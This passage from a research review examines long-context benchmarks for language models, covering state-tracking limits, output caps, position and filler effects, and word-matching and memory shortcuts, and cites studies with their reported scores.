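Moving the decoys next to the answer restored the scores and sometimes raised them above those without decoys. Jain and Velingker suggest that the cluster is distinctive, so the model can find it quickly and then examine it closely. If so, the cluster works like the conspicuous sentence in the needle test, and high scores on this version are weak evidence of how well the models search.

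They also increased the amount of searching by shortening the strings, so that 60,000 of them fit into the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4, now allowed to write up to 128,000 tokens, scored 92% on the original list and 10% on the list of shorter strings. A comparison by token count would treat the two lists as equally long, although the second has more than twice as many places to check.

### Four kinds of change

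StateBench, from the research institute Ai2, varies the kind of updates a model has to follow. Wiggers (2026), in *StateBench*, gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary the knife just before a murder, and the reader has to remember that Mary now has it. Some updates are easier to follow than others, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into four levels.

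The generator starts with a sequence in which variables receive new values or swap values with each other. It then rewrites the sequence to produce an easier version at each of the other levels. Suppose that $x$ is 4 and $y$ is 2 when the program swaps them:

| Kind of change | What replaces the swap | What determines the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | – | The values involved and the order of the swaps |
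| Change to own value | Subtract 2 from $x$, add 2 to $y$ | The last value set and all later additions and subtractions |
| New value | Set $x$ to 2 and $y$ to 4 | The last value set |
| Fixed value | Set $x$ to 4 and $y$ to 2 again | Any value set |

All four versions have the same variables and make changes in the same places, so a difference in scores should come mainly from the kind of change. The test set has 2 to 16 variables and 8 to 64,000 changes.

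Ai2's researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on fixed and new values. When variables changed based on their own values or swapped with others, accuracy fell to chance level once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These inputs are small compared with the models' context windows.

The wording of a problem also affects its difficulty, at least for smaller models. The benchmark presents each problem in six ways, including as computer code, as people moving between rooms, and as edits to a spreadsheet. On the fixed-value problems, which require only retrieval, small models scored almost perfectly when the lines looked like RULER's magic numbers but near chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet edits. A score in one format can reflect how familiar the format is as well as how well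 the model tracks changes. For the open models, the main results use whichever format gave the best score, so they show what a model can do under favourable conditions.

The StateBench paper also examines whether the harder kinds of change matter outside the benchmark, using Python functions from a test of code understanding. It measures sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable could affect the final result. In the benchmark, median sensitivity is 0.08 for fixed and new values and about 0.75 for the two harder kinds. The Python functions cluster at both ends of the scale, so some real code probably requires the harder kinds of tracking. In LEAPS, Yen and colleagues test the tracking of changes in real software projects. They show a model some files and a series of later edits from GitHub, then ask it for three to five lines of the final version.

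### What a fixed number of layers can track

In theory, swaps should be hard for most language models because they are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed number of layers and process all the tokens in a layer together. A sequence of 1,000 updates takes 1,000 steps if done one at a time, but the model has no more layers for it than for a sequence of ten. To answer immediately, it needs a shortcut that handles many updates in parallel.

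Such a shortcut exists for new values, because attention can pick out the most recent line that sets a variable. Additions also have one, because their order doesn't matter, so the model can count how often each amount appears and combine the counts. The StateBench paper proves that an idealised transformer can do both for inputs of any length, provided its numerical precision increases slowly with input length. Its construction uses eight layers to track a running total that wraps around at a prime number, much as a clock does at 12. Earlier proofs that assume fixed precision guarantee a shortcut only for new values.

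The order of swaps matters. Start with the values 1, 2 and 3 in $x$, $y$ and $z$. Swapping $x$ with $y$ and then $y$ with $z$ gives 2, 3, 1. Reversing the order of the swaps gives 3, 1, 2. For rearrangements of five or more items, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the right answer for sequences of every length, if a standard but unproven assumption about computation holds. The assumption is that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

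A given model could still succeed on a given input. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This way, 4,096 swaps take only 12 rounds, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. A StateBench input of 64,000 tokens contains at most a few thousand changes, so a network with dozens of layers might have room for the whole calculation. The theory only rules out a single network that works at every length, so it can't by itself explain why accuracy collapses at 64,000 tokens.

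Training is probably part of the explanation, since a network doesn't necessarily learn everything it could represent. Ai2's researchers trained small models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. Transformers learned the fixed-value problems but didn't reliably solve them on much longer sequences, even though in theory they can. Models with a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, which updates a fixed-size memory at each token, were perfect on everything except swaps at up to 64,000 changes. One variant can also track swaps in theory, but it began to fail at about ten times its training length. Olmo 3 Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines this variant with attention, scored no better than chance on swaps after ordinary training.

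*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* looks inside models that answer such questions and finds that they collect the relevant information at the last token and combine it there, rather than keeping an updated picture of the situation as they read. This works well when the latest value is the answer, but poorly when the model has to follow a long series of swaps.

A model can also track the state by writing out its reasoning. In the notation used for Michelangelo's Latent List task, each state is $s_i = u_i(s_{i-1})$. Once the model has written down $s_{i-1}$, it only has to find the next update and apply it to get $s_i$, which takes the same few layers however long the sequence is. It can then write down $s_i$ and continue from there. The number of sequential steps it can do grows with the amount it writes, so the fixed number of layers is no longer the obstacle. The model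 still has to find the right update every time, and it needs enough room to write.

### When an output limit looks like a reasoning limit

If a model writes $w$ tokens for each update and can write at most $C$ tokens in total, it can complete at most $C/w$ updates. With 10 tokens per update and a limit of 16,000, that is 1,600 updates. A model that never made a mistake would get every problem up to that length right and every longer one wrong, which would look like a sudden loss of ability on a graph.

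The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how quickly this can happen. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves. At 10 tokens a move, 12 disks take 40,950 tokens to write out and 13 disks take 81,910. If the limit is 64,000 tokens, even a perfect player who has to list every move will solve the 12-disk puzzle and fail the 13-disk one.

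Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem while building GSM-∞. On their easiest problems, accuracy fell suddenly at high numbers of operations. They found that models trained to reason in writing wrote such long arguments that they reached the output limit, which was 4,000 tokens for many of them. So they replaced the question with a harder one, asking for every variable with a given value instead of the value of one variable. Models then failed after fewer operations, before reaching the limit. Output limits may still have contributed to the steep declines on the other problems, since a limit also produces high accuracy followed by a sharp drop.

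In PredicateLongBench, GPT-5.4 found the ordered run of five in 62% of lists when it could write up to 16,000 tokens, and in 92% when it could write up to 128,000. Each list is about 128,000 tokens long, so under the lower limit a model can't copy out more than an eighth of it while checking. Jain and Velingker report that running out of tokens was the main cause of failure across all the models, so many of the low scores in their main results partly measure how concisely a model can work.

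The limit is only part of the explanation, though. GPT-5.4's scores on the harder versions also improved as its limit increased, but they always stayed well below its score on the basic task. The researchers retried five questions on which Claude had run out of tokens, this time with a limit of 64,000. It ran out again on some, and on the others it wrote between 50,000 and 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer. The open models' written reasoning shows similar behaviour. Some found the right part of the list, expressed doubt and then kept repeating the same line, while others copied out long stretches of the list, even when instructed not to.

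## Does length alone lower performance?

Adding text to a prompt changes more than its length. If the locker task grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 because the program adds more lockers, the right locker is harder to find among far more lockers and is probably further from the question. To test length alone, an experimenter has to hold these other factors fixed, which is difficult because the content and position of the added text can also affect performance.

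### Moving the evidence

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues varied the answer's position while keeping length fixed. They took 2,655 questions people had typed into Google and gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each one. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were those a search program ranked as most relevant among passages without it. The researchers then moved the answer passage up and down the list.

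Accuracy usually followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score varied by more than 20 points with position. Its worst scores with 20 or 30 passages were lower than its score with no passages at all (56.1%). It scored 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer.

The study is weaker evidence about length, because the researchers lengthened the input by adding more wrong passages, which are distractors.

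The position effect now looks much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 20 passages and five positions in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Each score rests on 500 questions, so gaps of two or three points could be largely due to chance, though most models still did slightly worse in the middle. The test was also easier than the original in one respect, because its wrong passages were random rather than the most relevant ones a search could find. Chroma placed needles at 11 depths in its 2025 experiments and found no notable effect of position.

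*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) offers an explanation for the U-shape. In most language models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first tokens can therefore influence all the later ones, and this influence builds up from layer to layer. The last token has a direct route to the output. Chowdhury proves that a simplified model is biased towards both ends of the input before any training. Training can reduce this bias.

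### Padding a fixed problem

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) kept each problem fixed and changed the padding around it. Each problem was a true-or-false question that required two facts. For example, one paragraph says Ethan Washington is in John's living room, another says the room has a marble floor, and the question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. As padding lengthened the input from about 250 tokens to 3,000, average accuracy across five models fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing.

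Accuracy also fell as the input grew when the two paragraphs were next to each other, whether at the start, in the middle or at the end. In another version, the padding was only copies of the two paragraphs, so the model had no irrelevant text to ignore and nothing to search for. Accuracy still fell with length, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant padding.

Some of the drop in performance came from models not following instructions. On longer inputs, they more often replied that the text didn't contain enough information, which counted as wrong. They also tended to answer "false", and some answered before writing out their reasoning, though they had been told to reason first.

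### When the model can recite the evidence

A model might still fail on a padded problem because it can't find the facts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. To check retrieval, they tested in a separate run whether the model could recite both parts word for word, and counted a single wrong character as a failure.

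They used four tasks: adding up three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics from GSM8K, multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and short programming problems. The first row below shows the scores of Llama 3.1 8B without filler, and the others show how many points it lost with 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Variable sums | School maths | Exam questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
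| None (score) | 96–97% | 86–88% | 63% | 57% |
| Essays between evidence and question | −85 | −12 | −24 | −48 |
| Blank space between evidence and question | −48 | −7 | −20 | −32 |
| Blank space before both | −20 | −7 | −19 | −18 |
| Masked tokens between evidence and question | −50 | −20 | −21 | −50 |

With essays as filler, Llama still recited 97% of the exam questions exactly, the same share as without filler, but it answered far fewer correctly. On variable sums, it recited 83% of the items and solved 11%.

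The word "perfect" in the title is a little strong. A model that can recite a passage when told to may not use it when told only to answer. Retrieval also got worse in some conditions. Mistral 7B, the other open model, scored 29 points lower at reciting the exam questions at 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of its 32,000-token window.

Blank space lowered performance less than essays did, so the content of the filler matters. Distance matters too, because on variable sums and programming Llama lost less when the blanks came before both the evidence and the question, which kept the two together. But on exam questions Llama lost about 20 points in every condition. Neither distance nor the content of the filler explains that loss well, so it is the study's best evidence that length itself lowers performance.

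In the most extreme condition, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but still counted it when numbering the positions of later tokens. The model could therefore attend only to the short version of the problem, but the position numbers jumped by up to 30,000 between the evidence and the question. Llama did about as badly as it did with visible blanks, or worse.

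*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes what this condition measures, because models never encounter such jumps in training and the jumps themselves could lower accuracy. (This Liu is not the first author of *Lost in the Middle*.) Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in 32,000 tokens of filler and asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for the code. When the filler was visible and consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, accuracy was 96–99%. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to 48–54%.

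Blank space has a similar problem, because long runs of it are evidently not a neutral filler, at least for the same small model. On MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of filler, the model scored 57.5% with ordinary visible filler, 53.9% with masked filler and only 36.0% with blanks, compared with 59.1% without any filler. Liu didn't test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens, so these results don't explain why Llama lost 24 points with 30,000 tokens of ordinary essays.

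Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models on prompts padded with blank space. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right at every length. On MMLU at 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point and Gemini lost 4. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points but Gemini gained 6. The Claude results look unreliable. Claude's MMLU score fell from 82% to about 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably refusing or answering in the wrong format. Its figures for variable sums are identical to those for programming, which suggests a copying error. The researchers ran every experiment once.

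In another test, Mistral first copied out the evidence, then solved the problem from that copy in a fresh, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original input, this raised its score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could clearly find what it needed. But the procedure both shortened the input and separated finding the evidence from solving the problem, so the gain doesn't show how much length alone had lowered the score.

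### What the filler contains

Chroma studied filler more closely in *Context Rot*, testing 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. Chroma sells retrieval software, but it released the code so others could check the results.

In one experiment, the question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The researchers wrote eight needles that answered it, some worded more like the question than others, and measured the similarity with software that compares meanings. They also checked that the haystack contained no other answer. In short inputs, the better models found even the less similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the more similar ones.

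Chroma attributes the decline to length because the needle and question stayed the same, but a longer haystack also contains more passages that could be mistaken for the needle. The needles were about writing, a common theme of the surrounding essays, so the most similar other passage in 100,000 tokens is likely to resemble the needle more than the most similar one in 1,000. This harder search could also explain why performance fell faster when the needle's wording matched the question less closely.

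Adding one deliberate distractor lowered accuracy further, adding four lowered it more, and the drop grew with length. One distractor gave the best tip from a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice.

The researchers also shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order, and all 18 models did better on the shuffled text. They had expected the needle to be harder to spot because it would no longer interrupt an argument. Chroma has no explanation for the result, but it shows that inputs with the same length, words and needle can differ in difficulty.

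A copying task required almost no searching. The model had to reproduce a series of up to 10,000 words, such as "apple" repeated throughout with "apples" at one point. Every model became less accurate as the series grew. Some kept writing the repeated word until they reached their output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drifted into unrelated text. The task also tests long output and counting, because the output grows with the input and the model has to track its position among identical words.

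Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated length from similarity in real documents. They asked 270 questions, each about one document, and added either four documents on the same topic or four of similar length on other topics:

| Model | Source document alone | With four unrelated documents | With four on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
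| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

The unrelated documents lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.7 points. Documents on the same topic lowered scores more than unrelated ones did for GPT-5 mini and Grok, but not for Gemini. Differences this small are hard to establish with 270 questions. The clearest is the difference between the two kinds of document for GPT-5 mini, which is statistically significant when the researchers combine the results for two and four documents.

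The far larger drop in Liu's experiment shows the effect of contradictions more than that of distractors. When the filler consisted of other sentences about secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But the program drew the filler's subjects from only 51 nouns, so at 32,000 tokens about 50 sentences gave the river a different code. Nothing in the text marked 4821 as the right one, so a careful human reader couldn't have answered either. In shorter contexts without such a contradiction, accuracy was 97–100%, even though the sentences had the same form.

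### Has the effect shrunk?

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested the question by removing text instead of adding it. In BABILong, where short stories are scattered through old books, Arjmandi kept every story sentence and cut book text, aiming for a quarter of the original length. The originals had up to 32,000 tokens of book text.

| Model | Full text | Shortened text |
|---|---|---|
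| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The cuts both shortened the inputs and removed distracting sentences, so either change could explain the gains for Haiku and Sonnet. The scores of the two stronger models changed little, so neither length nor the book text can have lowered their scores much. A quarter of the items had no book text to remove, so the average gains on the rest were about a third larger than those in the table. Arjmandi also removed irrelevant links from 50 GraphWalks items, and no model's score changed significantly.

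Two other studies also found that adding filler had little effect. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models had to process many items in one prompt. Success rates stayed broadly similar when filler more than doubled the prompt's length but the number of items stayed the same. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that length did not generally limit performance, although some models did much worse when the filler was in English rather than Korean.

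GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on OpenAI MRCR are further evidence that a model can find the right passage in a long input. But longer inputs lowered scores on LURCH, especially when the evidence was scattered.

Reasoning problems provide the clearest sign that irrelevant text can still lower performance. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. The whole problem came at the end, so the model didn't have to search for it or piece it together, and the extract was easy to distinguish from the problem.

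| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

Gemini's loss is small enough to be chance, and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions didn't change. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. So the effect has become small or disappeared in some strong models but persists in others. None of these studies repeats Du and colleagues' full set of conditions on a leading model from late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain.

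### Which explanations survive?

Performance fell in the Shakespeare experiment, and in Du and colleagues' test with blanks before both parts, even though everything needed to answer was at the end of the input. Failure to find the evidence therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neither a position in the middle nor a long distance between evidence and question can be the only cause. Look-alike distractors can't be the only cause either, because accuracy also fell when the input was padded with blanks or with copies of the relevant paragraphs. All of these factors still lower performance in other settings.

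Another possible explanation is that extra tokens dilute attention, leaving less weight for the relevant ones. Liu measured how much attention five small models gave to the sentence with the code. The amount of attention explained 35–58% of the trial-to-trial variation in how much each model lost, while length explained at most 8%. But most of that relationship came from contexts with contradictory codes, and in the others attention explained only 2–10%. Dilution also can't explain the losses with masked filler, because masked tokens receive no attention.

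Those losses fit better with the idea that models do badly on inputs unlike their training data. A jump in position numbers, thousands of blanks, and an olympiad problem after a Shakespeare play are all unusual inputs. Du and colleagues also suspect a bias that models acquire in training. If that's right, the apparent effect of length depends on a model's training and could shrink without any change in its architecture.

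Rodionov and colleagues found a more specific cause in models that write out their reasoning. These models check their work less when irrelevant text is added to the prompt. With Qwen3-32B on easier mathematics problems, the added Shakespeare text shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. The researchers also took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The earlier reasoning was identical, so the extra text must have made the model more likely to stop.

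Less checking can't explain Llama's losses on exam questions, though, because Du and colleagues had it give only the number of the right option, without written reasoning. It may not fully explain the results for reasoning models either. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples that included irrelevant text. Adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare then barely shortened its reasoning, from an average of 2,869 tokens to 2,806, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. With 500 problems, that drop could be chance. If it is real, the model lost accuracy even though it kept checking its work.

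## Can a model score well without the reasoning the task is meant to test?

A right answer is evidence of reasoning only if the model couldn't have reached it by an easier method, which researchers call a shortcut. In a synthetic task, a model might match words in the question to words in the text, spot a sentence that looks out of place, or fill a gap from prior knowledge. It might also have been trained on the same kind of task, or use a computer program to find the answer.

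### Matching words

Kamradt's needle shares words with the question, which helps a model find it. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this help. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The two sentences share only the word "to", so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

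Some questions need one step of association and others need two. If the needle is that Stuart has been vegan for years, the one-step question is who can't eat fish-based meals. The two-step question is who can't eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish.

The researchers first measured each model's accuracy on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, then lengthened the haystack, which consists of text from books. They define effective length as the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-input score. The last column gives the same models' effective lengths on RULER, where Hsieh and colleagues tested them:

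| Model | Short inputs | 32K | Effective length, NoLiMa | Effective length, RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 79.8% | 16K | – |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 69.7% | 8K | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 48.2% | 2K | over 128K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5% | 43.2% | 2K | 64K |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 29.8% | 4K | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 14.2% | 1K | 32K |

The original study covered about a dozen models (GPT-4.1 came later). At 32,000 tokens, all except GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than half of what they had scored on short inputs. Gemini had to score only 78.7% to pass on NoLiMa, compared with 85.6% on RULER, so a stricter threshold on NoLiMa does not explain the gap between the last two columns. GPT-4.1 found every plain needle in inputs of up to a million tokens, but it scored 64.7% on NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens.

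Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, which has more trouble picking out relevant text in a long input when that text shares no words with the question. The earlier calculation of attention weights suggests how this could happen. Suppose a needle that repeats words from the question has a relevance score 10 higher than every other token's, and one related to the question only by association has a score 6 higher. Among 1,000 tokens, the first gets 96% of the attention and the second 29%, which may be enough for the model to use either. Among 32,000 tokens, the first still gets 41%, but the second gets only 1.2%. These scores are invented, so the example illustrates the explanation but isn't evidence for it.

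Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests knowledge and non-literal matching together. Most of the models evidently had the knowledge, since they did well on short inputs, but they may have become worse at applying it as the input grew. Several models similarly got worse at self-contained mathematics problems after a long extract from Shakespeare. Chroma's own needles better isolate the effect of wording, and performance on them also fell faster when the wording was less like the question's.

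Written reasoning ought to help with NoLiMa. A model that has noted that brandade contains fish can look for someone who avoids fish. Modarressi and colleagues tested this on NoLiMa-Hard, the ten question-needle pairs that had been hardest for earlier models:

| Model | Short inputs | 4K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100.0% | 94.4% | 74.9% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 73.9% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
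| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 96.0% | 69.8% | 54.5% | 45.4% |
| o1 | 99.9% | 92.0% | 60.1% | 31.1% |
| o4-mini | 99.6% | 57.4% | 20.2% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning in steps | 97.1% | 73.0% | 31.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 98.3% | 55.5% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score by more than 17 points at 4,000 tokens but by only about one point at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, o4-mini, which reasons before answering, also did far worse than GPT-4.1, which answered directly. One likely reason is that the model's notes may still not contain the word it needs to find, as when it has written "fish" but the text says "vegan".

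Newer models do much better. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) adapted some of NoLiMa's needles for inputs of up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens. At that length, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% on one-step questions and 93% on two-step questions. GPT-5 scored 94% and 81%, and GPT-4.1 scored 81% and 62%. Each score appears to rest on only 16 questions, so Gemini would have answered just two more two-step questions correctly than GPT-5 (15 against 13). All the questions were about food or drink that someone avoids. The results are good evidence that the steep decline seen in 2025 is not inevitable, but there were too few questions to rank Gemini and GPT-5.

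Scores on these questions also depend on the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for the answer with citations to the supporting lines against one that asked the model to reason briefly and didn't require citations. The second prompt raised accuracy by an average of 27.2 points on two-step questions and 8.5 on one-step questions. Asking for both reasoning and citations raised it by 12.3 and 2.2 points. So some apparent failures to find the needle can be failures to work out the second association without writing it down.

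Small models still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, an open model, scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. The model scored 85.2% and 75.4% on a question-answering task at the same lengths. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how a model represents word positions, raised the NoLiMa scores to 38.0% and 8.3%. It helped an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, more, raising its scores from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Such a large gain from changing how the model handles positions suggests that the older model often had the knowledge it needed but failed to find the needle.

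### Needles that stand out

A needle can also stand out because its topic or style differs from the text around it. A model can find the answer by picking out the one sentence about sandwiches among essays on programming and start-ups, without using the question. This could work in a haystack of any length, as long as nothing else looked odd.

Chroma tested how much it helps models when a needle's topic differs from the haystack's. It wrote needles about writing advice, which suit Paul Graham's essays, and needles about search software, which suit a collection of research papers. It then placed both kinds in both haystacks. In the essays, models did significantly better with the needles about software. In the papers, they did about equally well with both kinds.

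Chroma concludes that topic doesn't have a uniform effect, and that two topics are too few to generalise from. But the result could also arise if being out of place always helps and the software needles were easier. Let $f$ be the advantage of being out of place and $e$ the advantage of the software needles in either haystack. In the essays, the software needles have both advantages, so they lead by $f + e$. In the papers, the writing needles are out of place but the software needles are easier, so the writing needles lead by $f - e$, which is close to zero if the two advantages are about equal. The software needles may well have been easier, since they were somewhat more similar to their question. Chroma's software for comparing meanings gave them similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.83, against 0.45 to 0.78 for the writing needles.

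Models can find needles easily even when every line of the haystack has the same format. Banerjee and colleagues also built a haystack entirely from numbered one-sentence facts, drawn from a pool of 66,834. Two of them were needles that the model had to combine, for example by linking a company to its product. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. The researchers had deliberately kept the other facts from resembling the needles, and they think this made the needles easy to isolate.

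OpenAI MRCR and GraphWalks avoid the problem by using distractors that resemble the answer in form and content. In OpenAI MRCR, the wrong poems about tapirs answer the same request as the right one, and in GraphWalks, the irrelevant links look like the relevant ones.

Such uniform material makes the effect of length harder to measure. As Chroma points out, a lower score on a longer GraphWalks item could be due to the length or the larger graph. OpenAI MRCR has less of this problem because the number of identical requests doesn't grow with the conversation.

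These tests still allow word matching. A node has the same name wherever it appears in a graph, and a request for a poem about tapirs contains the words "poem" and "tapirs". NoLiMa limits word matching, but the text to be found may stand out, since a remark about someone's diet may look out of place in an extract from a novel. GraphWalks is hard even with exact matches at every hop, so matching words is not enough to solve it. But a model that does well on GraphWalks could still fail to find a passage worded differently from the question.

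### Filling gaps from memory

A task meant to require two facts may require only one if the model already knows the other. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by adding a second needle that stated the connecting fact, such as what a drink contains. They then asked each model for the answer and the lines it was based on.

Averaged across the models, 76.2% of answers were correct, but only 49.9% were both correct and correctly cited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the needle about the person 64.6% of the time and the one with the connecting fact 21.4% of the time, while GPT-4o cited them 71.3% and 20.9% of the time. These models could probably supply the connecting fact without finding it in the text. However, a missing citation doesn't prove that a model ignored a line, and some models showed the reverse pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini cited the connecting fact 88.4% of the time and the person 54.9%.

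The researchers then replaced the connecting fact with a false one, such as that black coffee has milk in it, so that a model's own knowledge would lead it to the wrong conclusion. They told the models to rely only on the text. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by about 16 points. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall. The drop may understate how often models rely on memory, because if only one person in the text avoids any food or drink, a model can name that person without accepting the false fact.

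Designers usually keep models from answering from memory by inventing the facts, as with the random locker codes. Real data give much weaker protection, even when they come as a graph. *GRAPHWALK* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) cites earlier work on popular tests that ask about graphs of real-world facts. In some of these tests, language models answered more than 30% of the questions without seeing the graphs. *GRAPHWALK* therefore uses random graphs with meaningless labels.

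### Practising the format

Generating new test items stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still be trained on items of the same kind. Kuratov and colleagues trained small models on BABILong tasks, and these models then beat GPT-4 on them, but that doesn't show that they would also be better at reading a novel.

Training of this kind needs no access to the test items. In *LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026), two small open models wrote their own long-context exercises and then learned from them. For the reasoning exercises, the model first invented a set of people, organisations and facts, along with questions, answers and misleading near-copies of the facts. It then spread the facts over eight long documents. It wrote the answers before the documents, so it didn't have to work them out from a long text it might misread.

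The retrieval exercises follow the format of OpenAI MRCR. The model wrote several replies to the same request, and a program scattered them through a long conversation and added a prompt for one of them. Wan and Chen took the types of writing and the subjects from OpenAI's public dataset. Like OpenAI, they required a random string at the start of the answer and scored the rest with SequenceMatcher. The training exercises therefore shared the benchmark's format, instructions and scoring rule, but the replies were new, so a developer who searched the training data for copies of the benchmark's conversations would probably find none.

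The models were trained by reinforcement learning. They attempted each exercise eight times, and the training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wan and Chen kept only reasoning questions that the model got right some of the time, because it would learn nothing from those it always got right or always got wrong.

Scores on new exercises of both kinds rose during training. To find out which exercises helped on other tasks, Wan and Chen also trained one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on each kind separately. They tested it on five benchmarks that didn't include MRCR:

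| Training exercises | LongBench | LongBench v2 | FRAMES | AA-LCR | LongReason | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 79.7 | 54.7 |
| Retrieval only | 64.5 | 41.7 | 52.2 | 33.0 | 77.9 | 53.9 |
| Reasoning only | 67.0 | 42.6 | 54.6 | 34.0 | 78.6 | 55.4 |
| Equal parts | 67.3 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 81.0 | 56.0 |
| Two parts reasoning, one part retrieval | 67.2 | 43.3 | 55.8 | 39.5 | 81.3 | 57.4 |

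The retrieval exercises alone raised two scores and lowered three. Most of the drop in the average comes from AA-LCR, where the model lost 3.5 points. That test has only 100 questions, each answered twice, so the loss amounts to seven answers out of 200. This is too few to conclude that MRCR-style practice does harm, but there is no sign in the table that it helps with other tasks when used alone.

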